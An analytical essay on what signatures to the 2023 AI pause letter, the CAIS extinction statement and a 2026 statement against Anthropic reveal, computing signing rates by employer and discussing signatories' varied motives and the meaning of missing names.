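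Moves like these can change how whole sectors compare, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a university has 100 AI researchers, of whom 40 are worried about extinction, and a lab has 50, of whom 10 are worried. Ten of the worried academics then take jobs at the lab. The university now has 30 worried people out of 90, and the lab has 20 out of 60, so the share is one third at both. A survey before the move would have found academics twice as likely to be worried as lab staff, and a survey after it would find no difference.

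Real moves are unlikely to balance so neatly, but the direction is plausible. Researchers who worry about AI have an obvious reason to join a lab's safety team. If enough of them do, the lab's staff will look more worried over time even if working there persuades nobody.

Students make this effect larger because nearly all of them leave their universities. Micah Carroll signed the pause letter as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov signed as a doctoral student at Cambridge. People with those names appear on the 2026 list at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. In 2023 they were counted as university members asking the labs to stop. If they were recorded under their later employers, they would look like lab staff asking their own companies to stop, which would be much more surprising.

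For this reason, updating the affiliations on an old list makes it worse evidence. If Song's entry changed to Meta, a Meta vice president would appear to have signed the extinction statement, and CAIS's remark about Meta's leaders would look false. If Musk's entry on the pause letter included xAI, the head of a frontier lab would appear to have signed it, though Musk had not yet announced xAI at the time. FLI's list of 111 prominent names would also include an Anthropic employee, because Alyssa Vance, who signed as a data scientist at Blue Rose Research, seems to have joined Anthropic since.

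It is better to record each signatory's employer at the time of signing in one column and any later employer in another, with a date for each. Claims about what a sector thought in 2023 should use the first column. The second can show where the signatories went, but the 2026 statement provides this information for only some of them. Because it was for employees of AI companies, it can identify people who moved into a lab or between labs, but not those who left a lab for a university, a non-profit or a government.

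## From counts of names to signing rates

Google DeepMind has 64 names on the extinction statement and Anthropic has 15, but in the summer of 2023 Google DeepMind had about sixteen times as many employees. An Anthropic employee was therefore more than three times as likely to have signed as a Google DeepMind employee.

The signing rate adjusts for a group's size. It is the number of signatories from the group divided by the group's base population, which is the number of people in it who could have signed. Both counts have to cover the same kind of people.

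The counts below come from the October 2024 copy of the extinction statement. Calculating signing rates for the pause letter isn't worthwhile, because the lists that give its signatories' employers are incomplete and include only three people from frontier labs.

### Staff numbers in 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic hired so quickly in 2023 that staff figures depend heavily on their date. In January, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) put OpenAI's staff at around 300. The technology news site The Information gave 375 for February. Steven Levy's September article for Wired, reposted as *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, gave about 500, and The Information gave 770 for late in the year.

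The Information also reports that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of the year and 300 near the end. The figure closest to the statement's release is 160, from Roose (2023), *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. Roose spent several weeks at the company before the article came out on 11 July.

Google DeepMind is harder to measure. Google DeepMind (2023) announced DeepMind's merger with Google Brain on 20 April, less than six weeks before the statement, so a headcount for the old DeepMind would be too small. In September 2025 The Information reported that the unit had 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The earlier figure is more suitable because Google has since moved other teams into the unit, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot.

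The headcount of 2,500 is a press estimate that DeepMind's audited accounts can't confirm. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) covers a single British company whose workforce is formally employed by other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent. The report lists staff and related costs of £826 million for 2023, which can't be converted into a headcount without knowing what people earned. If the estimate is wrong by up to 500 in either direction, the signing rate is between 2.1 and 3.2 percent.

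Staff numbers are easier to find for Microsoft and Meta, because listed companies publish them. In mid-2023 Microsoft had roughly 220,000 employees, Meta roughly 70,000 and Alphabet roughly 180,000.

None of these figures exactly matches the number of people who could have signed. The list nearly doubled after the day of release, so someone who joined Anthropic in November 2023 or left in August could still have added their name. The summer figures are about right if most lab employees signed in the first week, but if many signed later, the base population should be larger and the signing rates lower.

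### The order reverses

| Employer | Signatories | Staff in mid-2023 | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 160 | 9.4% |
| OpenAI | 29 | about 500 | 5.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | about 2,500 | 2.6% |
| All of Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | 86 | about 180,000 | 0.05% |
| Meta | 2 | about 70,000 | 0.003% |
| Microsoft | 6 | about 220,000 | 0.003% |

Google DeepMind has the most signatories of the three frontier labs and Anthropic the fewest, but ranking them by the share of employees who signed reverses the order. Microsoft has three times as many signatories as Meta but also about three times as many employees, so their signing rates are similar.

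Anthropic's signing rate is higher than OpenAI's whenever both are calculated with staff figures from the same part of 2023. It is 18 percent to OpenAI's 8 or 10 in the winter, 9 to 6 in the summer and 5 to 4 at the end of the year, so it falls from about double OpenAI's rate to about a third higher. The ranges for the whole year overlap, at 5 to 18 percent for Anthropic and 4 to 10 for OpenAI, but only because both companies were growing. To make the rates overlap, you would have to divide Anthropic's names by its staff late in the year and OpenAI's by its staff early in the year, which makes no sense.

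Staff growth also makes it hard to compare these counts with later ones. When Fortune reported on the July 2026 statement on slowing AI, more than 1,200 lab employees had signed it, about eleven times the 108 from the three labs who signed the extinction statement. But by late 2025 Google DeepMind had more than doubled in size and Anthropic had grown more than tenfold, so much of the increase could have come from hiring.

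### One company, several rates

Anthropic's 9.4 percent signing rate is a share of all its employees, including any recruiters, lawyers and office managers. A reader who wants to know what AI researchers think would divide by the number of researchers instead, and one interested in decision-makers would use a still smaller group.

The numbers of signatories in this table are real, but some of the base populations are guesses, marked "if", because Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a 2023 staff breakdown.

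| Group at Anthropic | Signatories | Base population | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, December 2023 | 15 | 300 | 5% |
| All staff, mid-2023 | 15 | 160 | 9% |
| Technical staff, if three quarters of the 160 | 14 | 120 | 12% |
| Technical staff, if half of the 160 | 14 | 80 | 18% |
| Senior technical staff, if there were 30 | 11 | 30 | 37% |
| Co-founders | 6 | 7 | 86% |

Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is the only signatory missing from the technical rows. The eleven senior people are five other co-founders, four team leads and the two professors who also work at Anthropic. The number of co-founders comes from *Anthropic*, an organisation chart (Pasricha, 2025). Roose also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, and Mann is not on the list. If he is counted as an eighth co-founder, the signing rate among co-founders falls to 75 percent.

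So "one in twenty people at Anthropic signed" and "nearly all of Anthropic's founders signed" both fairly describe the same fifteen names. Because critics and admirers of the company could each choose the description that suits them without misstating a number, a signing rate is only useful if the base population is stated next to it.

The choice matters even more at a company that does many other things. Moving from Google DeepMind to all of Alphabet adds 22 signatories but cuts the rate by a factor of about fifty, because the headcount then includes people who sell advertising and run data centres. Microsoft's and Meta's low rates have the same problem, so it would be unfair to compare them with Google DeepMind's 2.6 percent without adjusting for it.

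### Leaders and everyone else

Founders signed at such a high rate that they raise the rate for the whole company. In the next table, "leaders" means co-founders, chief executives, presidents, and chief operating, technology or science officers. The last column excludes leaders from both the signatory and staff counts.

| Employer | Leaders among the signatories | Signing rate for other staff, mid-2023 |
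|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 of 15 | 5.9% |
| OpenAI | 5 of 29 | 4.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 3 of 64 | 2.4% |
| Microsoft | 2 of 6 | 0.002% |
| Meta | 0 of 2 | 0.003% |

Leaders make up 40 percent of Anthropic's signatories and about 5 percent of Google DeepMind's. The definition of a leader is a little arbitrary. Counting Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's chief information security officer, would bring its leaders to four of 64 signatories, but no reasonable definition would close the gap with Anthropic.

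Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI disappears when leaders are excluded. If the December staff figures are also used, both companies have a signing rate of about 3.1 percent. There is therefore no clear evidence that ordinary employees of Anthropic were more willing to sign than those of OpenAI. Nearly all of Anthropic's founders signed, and in a company of 160 people, six founders are enough to raise the overall rate noticeably.

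Anthropic's other nine signatories are also fairly senior. Four are team leads, two are professors, and only three have ordinary job titles (two members of technical staff and a research scientist). Titles are a rough guide, because labs often call quite senior people "member of technical staff", but very few people on Anthropic's list are obviously junior. Google DeepMind's list includes dozens of research scientists and engineers, so it is better evidence about rank-and-file staff, even though its signing rate is lower.

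News reports mostly ignored this distinction. The Decoder shortened CAIS's remark about Meta's leaders to "Meta has not signed", although no company or lab signed the statement. That wording could lead readers to think that everyone at OpenAI agreed with Altman and everyone at Meta with LeCun.

For some purposes, a leader's signature matters more than a hundred others, because someone like Dario Amodei could change what Anthropic builds in a way that a research scientist there mostly could not. But leaders' signatures are evidence only about the people in charge. To learn about the staff, it is better to exclude the leaders, which leaves a signing rate of between 2 and 6 percent at all three labs on the summer figures. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the people who didn't sign disagreed.

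### How many AI academics were there?

A company has a payroll, but there is no equivalent list of "academics who work on AI". The signing rate for universities depends almost entirely on how one counts them.

Dividing all 388 academic signatories by everyone who teaches or does research at a university would be pointless, because most of those people study something other than AI and probably never heard of the statement. There are many more than a million of them worldwide, so the rate would be below 0.04 percent.

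The sensible starting point is the 163 academics whom CAIS labels "AI Scientists". Taking out the 16 who are emeritus or retired leaves 147.

One possible base population is people who publish at major AI conferences. For a survey in the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues the year before. Dividing 147 by 20,000 gives 0.7 percent, which is too low as a rate for academics because many of the 20,000 worked for companies and many others were students.

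No entry on the October 2024 copy of the list describes a student, but many describe research engineers and members of technical staff at the labs. A 27-year-old who had just joined OpenAI could easily be listed, but apparently not if they were still finishing a doctorate on the same subject at Berkeley. If students had no real chance of being listed, they don't belong in the base population.

If one in five of the 20,000 authors held a permanent university post, the signing rate would be 147 out of 4,000, or 3.7 percent, five times the earlier rate. One in five is a guess, and the true fraction could be half or double that. The 147 signatories also include people who may never publish at those venues, such as the professor of medical physics at Patras, so the numerator and denominator still cover different groups of academics.

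A broader definition lowers the rate further. Thousands of universities teach computer science, and many have a few people working on AI who publish at smaller conferences or in medical or engineering journals. If there were 15,000 AI academics by this definition, about 1 percent signed.

Looking at a single university doesn't help much either. The University of Toronto has eight current academics labeled "AI Scientists", not counting Roger Grosse, who is listed under Anthropic. If Toronto had 50 AI academics, its signing rate was 16 percent, well above Anthropic's. But Toronto stands out because it has so many signatories, while most universities have none, and because Hinton, whose name comes first on the statement, taught there. Choosing it after seeing the list is a bit like judging all companies by Anthropic.

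### Which comparisons survive

When an organization's base population is unknown, we can still calculate how large it would have to be for its signing rate to match another's. Only one of Meta's two signatories worked in AI research, so Meta would have had to employ about 39 AI researchers to match Google DeepMind's rate of 2.6 percent. It employed far more. Even with a low guess of 300 researchers, Google DeepMind's rate would have produced seven or eight signatories.

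Comparing whole companies gives the same result without having to guess how many research staff each has. Alphabet's signing rate is about seventeen times Meta's and Microsoft's. All three are very large companies with many employees who don't work on AI, so the comparison is at least roughly fair. The difference between Google and Meta is real, but it might come from who was invited to sign or from managers' attitudes as easily as from what researchers believed.

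Counts of zero need more careful interpretation. In its report on the release, CIO Dive said nobody had signed from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and neither company appears on the October 2024 copy. This is striking for a company as large as Amazon, but at a small company, a lack of signatories is weak evidence of a low signing rate. If 100 employees each had an independent 2.6 percent chance of signing, there would still be no names about 7 percent of the time. Colleagues tend to sign together, which makes both clusters and zeros more common than they would be if people signed independently.

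The ranking of the three labs is less certain than the gap between them and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both have higher signing rates than Google DeepMind on any of the 2023 staff figures, but only slightly higher, at 3.1 percent to 2.4 percent, when their leaders are excluded and the December figures are used. An error in the Google DeepMind headcount could account for most of that difference.

The 147 academics who signed would match Google DeepMind's signing rate if about 5,700 AI academics could have signed, OpenAI's if about 2,500 could have, and Anthropic's if about 1,600 could have. The lower numbers might describe professors who regularly publish at the top conferences. A worldwide count of everyone who teaches AI would probably be well above 5,700. The universities' signing rate could therefore be higher or lower than all three labs' rates, depending on who counts as an AI academic,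 which has no agreed definition.

If the academic group contains only professors, the lab group should contain only senior researchers. At Anthropic, that could raise the signing rate from 9 percent to more than 30 percent. Comparing a university's professors with a lab's entire staff overstates how willing academics were to sign relative to people at the labs.

A better test would start from a list of people, whether or not they signed. Someone could take every author at one large AI conference in 2022, record where each worked in May 2023, separate professors from students and senior lab researchers from junior ones, and then check who signed. This would select people from universities and labs by the same rule. It would still miss lab employees who don't publish, and matching thousands of names by hand would be tedious, but it could rank universities against labs, which the published lists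 can't do.

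## What a signature says about the signer's views

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the pause letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". He counts the same in a signing rate as someone who agreed with all of it, so even a perfectly measured rate would not show what the signatories believed.

The best evidence of how signatures relate to signers' views comes from Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students who asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. There seems to be no comparable study of the extinction statement, only what some of its signatories wrote or told reporters.

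### What the early signatories told two students

Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails asking for a half-hour interview, and offered two questionnaires to people short of time. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 percent, and spoke to 21 signatories. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. None of the interviewees whose jobs they describe worked at a frontier lab, so the study doesn't show why the few lab employees who signed the letter did so.

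Almost nobody signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some signatories still liked the idea, while others thought it was the wrong step.

On extinction, Struckman and Kupiec write, "Nor did a large majority" envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. That could mean that most people rejected the scenario, or only that fewer than a large majority accepted it. The first reading is probably right, because they later say that only "a few" shared the letter's focus on threats to human existence. But this describes what people worried about most, not what they thought possible. Vardi told them that "doomsday is not upon us", then added that he wasn't saying whether it was coming. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about a wave of convincing phishing emails,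 one of Vardi's concerns.

Most interviewees brought up job losses. Others talked about disinformation, weapons, people growing attached to chatbots, or the power of a few large companies. But all of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market.

Their reasons for signing varied as much as their worries:

| Signatory | View of the pause | What they hoped the letter would do |
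|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Perilli, former technology executive | Didn't expect one, and didn't want OpenAI to stop its work | Get attention from the press and regulators |
| James Koppel, software engineering trainer | Thought nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop | Persuade people to take existential risks more seriously |
| Peter Reiner, professor of psychiatry | Thought it would be wise to step back | Give companies cover for being cautious |
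| Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director at Northeastern University | Thought it was the wrong request, made for the wrong reasons | Have an effect on the public, given who else was signing |
| Joe Kwon, AI researcher | Could accept its failure | Draw attention to the risks and to proposals for regulation |

Reiner's idea of "cover" depends on competition between the companies. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and its managers have to justify that to investors and staff. They can cite a public letter from well-known experts in their defense. Perilli thought this was naive, because people with a chance to build the first human-level AI would hardly let a group of researchers get in their way.

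Perilli and Koppel both signed the request for a six-month stop, but neither held that position. Perilli didn't want companies to stop at all, and Koppel thought they should go no further.

Baeza-Yates disagreed with both the request and the reasons, and signed partly because the other names would attract attention. His own name then made the list a little more impressive to the next person, which makes it hard to treat each name as a separate piece of evidence. If many people signed for the same reason, a list could grow long without many of its signatories agreeing with the text.

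Struckman and Kupiec warn readers about their "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They emailed 143 people, of whom 37 contributed. If 28 of those 37 did not share the apocalyptic scenario, the share of doubters among all 143 could be anywhere from 20 to 94 percent, depending on the views of the other 106. The 143 were also mostly among the first to sign, so they may have had little in common with the thousands who filled in the web form later.

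Some signatories may also have played down their agreement with the letter in interviews because colleagues were mocking it. Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, after weeks of public criticism. The interviewees then read and approved what Struckman and Kupiec wrote about them, which protects against misquotation but gave them another chance to soften their views.

The study can't show what percentage of signatories feared extinction. It does show that some people signed for other reasons, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that. The pause letter's total is therefore not a count of people who think AI might kill everyone.

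### Why a long letter is hard to interpret

Unlike Vardi, Robert O'Callahan, a programmer at Google, signed because he agreed with what the letter said. His blog post *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (O'Callahan, 2023) lists several dangers: AI that destroys humanity, mass unemployment, and scams or warfare by people with powerful tools. He thought the possibility of extinction alone justified the letter's measures, and that the social and economic problems together were also enough to justify slowing down. So even though he agreed with the whole letter and explained his reasons clearly, his signature can't be attributed to a single worry.

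How much a long letter reveals about its signers' views depends on how people decide whether to sign. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, told Struckman and Kupiec that people sign a document if they agree with it on average. Dan Hendrycks, who worried that people would object to small details, assumed that readers would be stricter.

Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and every reader has an even chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. If readers sign only when they accept all ten, about one in a thousand will sign, and each signature shows agreement with every claim. If they sign when they accept at least six, 38 percent will sign, but the chance that a signatory accepts any particular claim is only 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for all readers. In reality, people who accept one claim about AI tend to accept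 others, so a real signature would be more informative than this. Still, a list is longer and harder to interpret when people sign despite disagreeing with some of the claims.

The interviews suggest that many early signatories of the pause letter were closer to Rosman's approach than to the strict one. Anyone using a signature as evidence of the signer's view on one claim in the letter, such as the loss of control, also needs an interview, a blog post or a survey answer from the same person.

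### Why a short sentence is hard to interpret too

A signature on the extinction statement can be hard to interpret, even though the statement has only one sentence. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

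Schneier's name was still on the Center for AI Safety's list in October 2024, so a careful count of university signatories includes a Harvard lecturer who publicly rejected the most obvious reading of the statement.

Schneier's mistake is understandable. People usually want to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars because either could kill millions, and few expect either to kill everyone. A reader who looked mainly at the comparison to these risks could take the sentence as a claim about how much effort AI deserves. Probably few signatories misread it as he did, since "extinction" is hard to miss in 22 words.

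Those who read it correctly could still disagree about almost everything else. The sentence treats extinction from AI as a real risk but gives no probability. A 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still call preventing it a global priority, and so could someone who thought the chance was 50 percent. The sentence also gives no date. Schneier agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. They may have been right, but nothing in the list of signatories could confirm it.

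The sentence also does not specify a remedy. A signatory might want a ban on larger models, more safety research or licences for AI companies, or might want their own lab to develop the technology first and do it carefully.

Some people signed for reasons other than a technical judgement about AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer he had signed because he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. That is a sensible reason to support a warning, but it is evidence of how McKibben thinks governments treat warnings and only weak evidence about AI.

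Some signatories also worried about present harms. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, who leads a robotics and machine-learning lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said the threats ranged from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe. Meyer complained that the statement directed attention away from harms such as propaganda and bias. That may be a fair criticism of its effect on the public, but it would be wrong to assume that its signatories didn't care about those harms.

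The extinction statement's vagueness helped CAIS gather names from people who would have objected to a more specific text. Lab employees are the clearest example. Three appear on the available lists for the pause letter, while 108 signed the extinction statement.

### Altman and the cost of signing

Sam Altman's complaint that the pause letter lacked technical nuance is compatible with signing the extinction statement. A rule telling companies when to stop training needs a precise threshold, but you can judge that a danger deserves attention without one, just as you can call road deaths a priority without proposing a speed limit.

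The two texts would also have affected Altman's company differently. The pause letter called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI was one of the companies with the most to lose from that. If Altman had signed it and OpenAI had then trained a stronger model, the contradiction would have been obvious. Vardi had no such model, so his university gave up nothing when he signed the letter, just as OpenAI gave up nothing when Altman signed the extinction statement.

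Altman made the two decisions about two months apart, and his opinion about extinction probably didn't change much in that time. Comparing his decisions is therefore more useful than comparing two people who each signed one text. But the comparison can't isolate a single cause, because the second text was shorter, asked for nothing and came from a different organisation.

Twenty-eight other people at OpenAI signed the extinction statement, but the available lists for the pause letter show none of Altman's colleagues under the company's name. His objection about nuance can't easily explain this difference. Some of the 28 may have shared it, and some may never have been invited to sign the pause letter, but the cost to their employer would have applied to all of them, which makes cost a more convincing explanation.

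Some employees of AI companies signed the letter anyway. O'Callahan, who signed it, begins his post by explaining that he works for Google and is giving his personal opinion. Three DeepMind researchers also signed. None of the four ran the company, so signing did not commit them to doing anything. A chief executive can't separate personal opinion from company policy as easily.

For the same reason, Altman's absence from the pause letter is poor evidence that he was unworried, and his name on the extinction statement is poor evidence that he wanted to slow down. The same is true of the other lab leaders who signed only the extinction statement.

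### People who signed both

A person who signed only the pause letter might have been thinking entirely about jobs and propaganda. If they also signed the extinction statement, they were probably concerned about extinction, though that may not be why they signed the pause letter.

Besides Bengio, Russell and the three DeepMind researchers, the people who signed both texts include Nancy Chang of Google and at least two of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees: reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto and MIT computer vision researcher Phillip Isola. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed Barto and Isola after the pause letter came out and before the extinction statement did, so the interviews are a rare record of what people who signed both were thinking in between.

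Barto, interviewed on 27 April, worried that a powerful system would pursue the goal its designers had specified instead of the one they wanted. He also disliked companies testing new systems on the public, which no civil engineer would do with a new kind of bridge. He wanted strong regulation of industry but no restriction on research. Isola, interviewed on 8 May, was most worried about weapons and an arms race between countries, but he was also excited about using AI to discover drugs.

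Neither Barto nor Isola mentions human extinction in the passages that Struckman and Kupiec quote, but both signed the extinction statement a few weeks later. This was a short step for Barto, because his worry about badly specified goals is one of the main arguments that AI could cause extinction. Isola may have seen extinction as one serious danger among several. Two people are far too few to show what was typical, but their cases show that someone could sign both texts without raising extinction first when they talked about AI.

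Signing both doesn't prove support for a pause either. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed both despite his doubts about a six-month pause. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna, who also signed both, were part of the campaign as co-founders of FLI. They may well hold the views in both texts more firmly than anyone, but they aren't representative of the professors and engineers who signed when FLI or CAIS asked them to.

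### A coalition against Anthropic

In November 2026 CAIS collected signatures for a third text, which shows that people who sign the same statement can hold very different views. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems) while racing to achieve it, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its own pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on readers to reject the company's attempt to amass power.

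In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had joined a "rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described its role more directly in *AISN #86*, writing that CAIS had led the statement, which more than 1,000 people had signed.

The coalition was unusual. Its signatories included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that accelerationists like Verdon want people to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks told reporters that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

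Some signatories explained why they had signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre argued that people would lose control of AI systems that could improve themselves. He wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing them and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. An accelerationist would presumably reject both ideas, but could easily object to one company gaining power over the technology or lobbying for regulations that suit it. The statement also makes these complaints, so each side could find something in it to support.

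Counting all the signatories as people afraid of losing control of AI would mean including the founder of e/acc. Counting everyone who signed the pause letter as afraid of extinction is the same mistake, but harder to spot. The three sentences make at least six separate claims about Anthropic, so a short text can have the same problems as a long one.

Readers should also check which words people signed. The Future of Life Institute's article quotes the statement as "we must curb Anthropic's political influence", but the published text doesn't contain that phrase. The phrase may come from an earlier draft. Curbing a company's political influence is a more definite aim than rejecting its attempt to amass power, and some people might have agreed to one but not the other.

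The 2023 extinction statement did not address whether a company that feared AI should build it, and the 2026 list also makes this gap easier to see. At least 16 of the 92 people on an early copy of the list had signed the statement, including Hendrycks, Tegmark, McKibben and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Dario Amodei and 14 others at Anthropic had signed it too. They had all agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Three and a half years later, some of them were calling Amodei's company reckless for the way it was building AI, which they could do without having changed their minds.

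### The narrowest claims

A signature on the pause letter is evidence that the person was willing to publicly back a call to slow the development of the most powerful AI models. The person probably also thought development was moving too fast, since every signatory who spoke or wrote to Struckman and Kupiec thought so. A signature alone doesn't show whether the person wanted a six-month pause, expected one or feared extinction.

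A signature on the extinction statement is evidence that the person was willing to say publicly that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war among the world's priorities. Most signatories probably also thought extinction was possible, because the statement depends on it, but Schneier shows that this assumption can be wrong about an individual. A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thought extinction was, or what they wanted anyone to do about it.

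By signing, 108 people at three frontier labs publicly called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they did not say that they expected AI to cause extinction or wanted their employers to slow down.

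## Who chooses to sign, and what a missing name means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both thought the pause letter asked for too little. Soares signed it anyway, but Yudkowsky didn't. Anyone who judged their views by their signatures would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about whether the letter asked for enough.

Most people in every sector signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. Even at Anthropic, which has the highest signing rate of the three frontier labs, about nine in ten employees did not sign the extinction statement. They may have disagreed with it, never seen it, or agreed but not bothered to sign, and the signing rate would be the same in each case.

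### Three numbers behind a signing rate

Before signing a statement, people have to hear about it in time, agree with it and decide to say so in public. If nobody signs without agreeing, then:

signing rate = share asked × share holding the view × chance that a holder who is asked signs

"Asked" covers everyone who was invited to sign or came across the form while it was open. The formula also assumes that the people the organisers reached were as likely to hold the view as those they missed.

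Here are two invented sectors:

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share asked | 20% | 60% |
| Share holding the view | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that a holder who is asked signs | 30% | 50% |
| Signing rate | 3% | 6% |

Suppose two sectors each have 1,000 people, some of whom worry that AI might cause human extinction. Sector A has 500 worried people, of whom the organisers reach 100 and 30 sign. Sector B has 200 worried people, but the organisers reach 120 of them, and 60 sign. Sector B has twice as many signatories despite having fewer worried people, so a reader with only the two lists would wrongly rank it as the more worried sector.

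Real differences in who heard about a statement could easily be this large. One message in a company chat channel can reach everyone at a small lab, but the world's AI professors share no such channel. Anthropic's signing rate on the extinction statement was 9.4 percent, and the rate for AI academics may have been about 3.7 percent. If an Anthropic employee was two and a half times as likely as an academic to have been asked, that alone would explain the gap, even if both groups were equally worried.

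The assumption that organisers reach a fair cross-section is probably wrong too, since people running a campaign approach likely supporters first. Suppose the organisers in sector A know roughly who agrees with them, so that 160 of the 200 people they ask are worried. If each worried person still has a 30 percent chance of signing, the organisers now get 48 signatures. The sector's signing rate rises from 3 to 4.8 percent, although nobody in it has changed their mind.

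### What a signing rate rules out

Suppose 5 percent of a sector signs. If the organisers asked everyone and everyone who agreed signed, then 5 percent of the sector holds the view. But if only one person in twenty heard about the statement, or everyone heard and only one in twenty got round to signing, the whole sector could agree. A 5 percent signing rate is therefore compatible with any level of agreement from 5 to 100 percent.

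Knowing whom the organisers invited might narrow that range, but checking the names more carefully won't. If the organisers asked a tenth of the sector and 5 percent of the sector signed, then at least half of the people they asked agreed. If they chose those people more or less at random, at least half of the whole sector must agree. If they wrote to known sympathisers, the lower bound on agreement across the sector is still 5 percent.

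Lowering the upper bound requires knowing how willing people who agreed with the text were to sign it. If everyone in the sector saw the text, and at least a quarter of those who agreed with it signed, no more than 20 percent can have agreed. A survey could measure this by asking worried researchers whether they had seen the text and whether they had signed it. Nobody seems to have run such a survey for either of the 2023 texts.

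The signing rate is a lower bound on agreement only if everyone who signs holds the view, and Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement without holding it. If every signatory were like him, a 5 percent signing rate would be compatible with no agreement at all. More realistically, if three quarters of the signatories hold the view, a 5 percent signing rate guarantees only that 3.75 percent of the sector does. The correction is probably small for the extinction statement, but it could be large when the pause letter is used to measure fear of extinction, because many of its early signatories had other worries.

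Google DeepMind's signing rate of 2.6 percent shows that some of its staff thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Based on that rate alone, the share who thought so could be 3 percent or 90 percent.

### How much one missing name reveals

The same model can estimate the chance that someone who didn't sign is worried. In sector A, 970 of the 1,000 people didn't sign, and 470 of them are worried. That is 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for the whole sector, so a missing name is almost no evidence of what that person thinks. In sector B, 15 percent of those who didn't sign are worried, compared with 20 percent of the whole sector.

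We can infer more from a missing name when the person would almost certainly have signed if they agreed. If 50 of 100 famous researchers agree with the statement, and 90 percent of those 50 hear of it and sign, the list will have 45 of their names. Of the 55 who are not on the list, only five, or 9 percent, agree with it.

CAIS could reasonably point out that Meta's leaders had not signed, because they run one of the world's largest AI research groups and could hardly have missed the statement. An engineer further down the company might never have heard of it. But even a leader might have had a reason for not signing other than disbelief in the danger.

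### Reasons for not signing

Several well-known people explained why they stayed off the pause letter, and their reasons have little in common:

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | View of the pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Far too weak |
| Nate Soares | Yes | Yes | Too weak, but a step in the right direction |
| Bill Gates | No | Yes | Asking one group to pause wouldn't solve the problem |
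| Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell | No | No | Exaggerated future dangers and neglected present harms |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | Wrong in its premise |

Yudkowsky explained in TIME on 29 March 2023 why he had not signed the pause letter. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none and respected the people who had signed, but he believed the letter understated the danger. He expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A study that counted everyone missing from the letter as unconcerned would therefore misclassify one of the people most worried about AI.

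Soares, by contrast, signed the letter while agreeing more with Yudkowsky's essay, as Zvi reported. The two colleagues differed over whether to support a proposal that fell short of what they wanted. In the model's terms, they held the same view but had different chances of signing. Both later signed the extinction statement.

Gebru, Bender and Mitchell objected for the opposite reason. The pause letter cites their 2021 paper with Angelina McMillan-Major on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four said they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary powerful minds.

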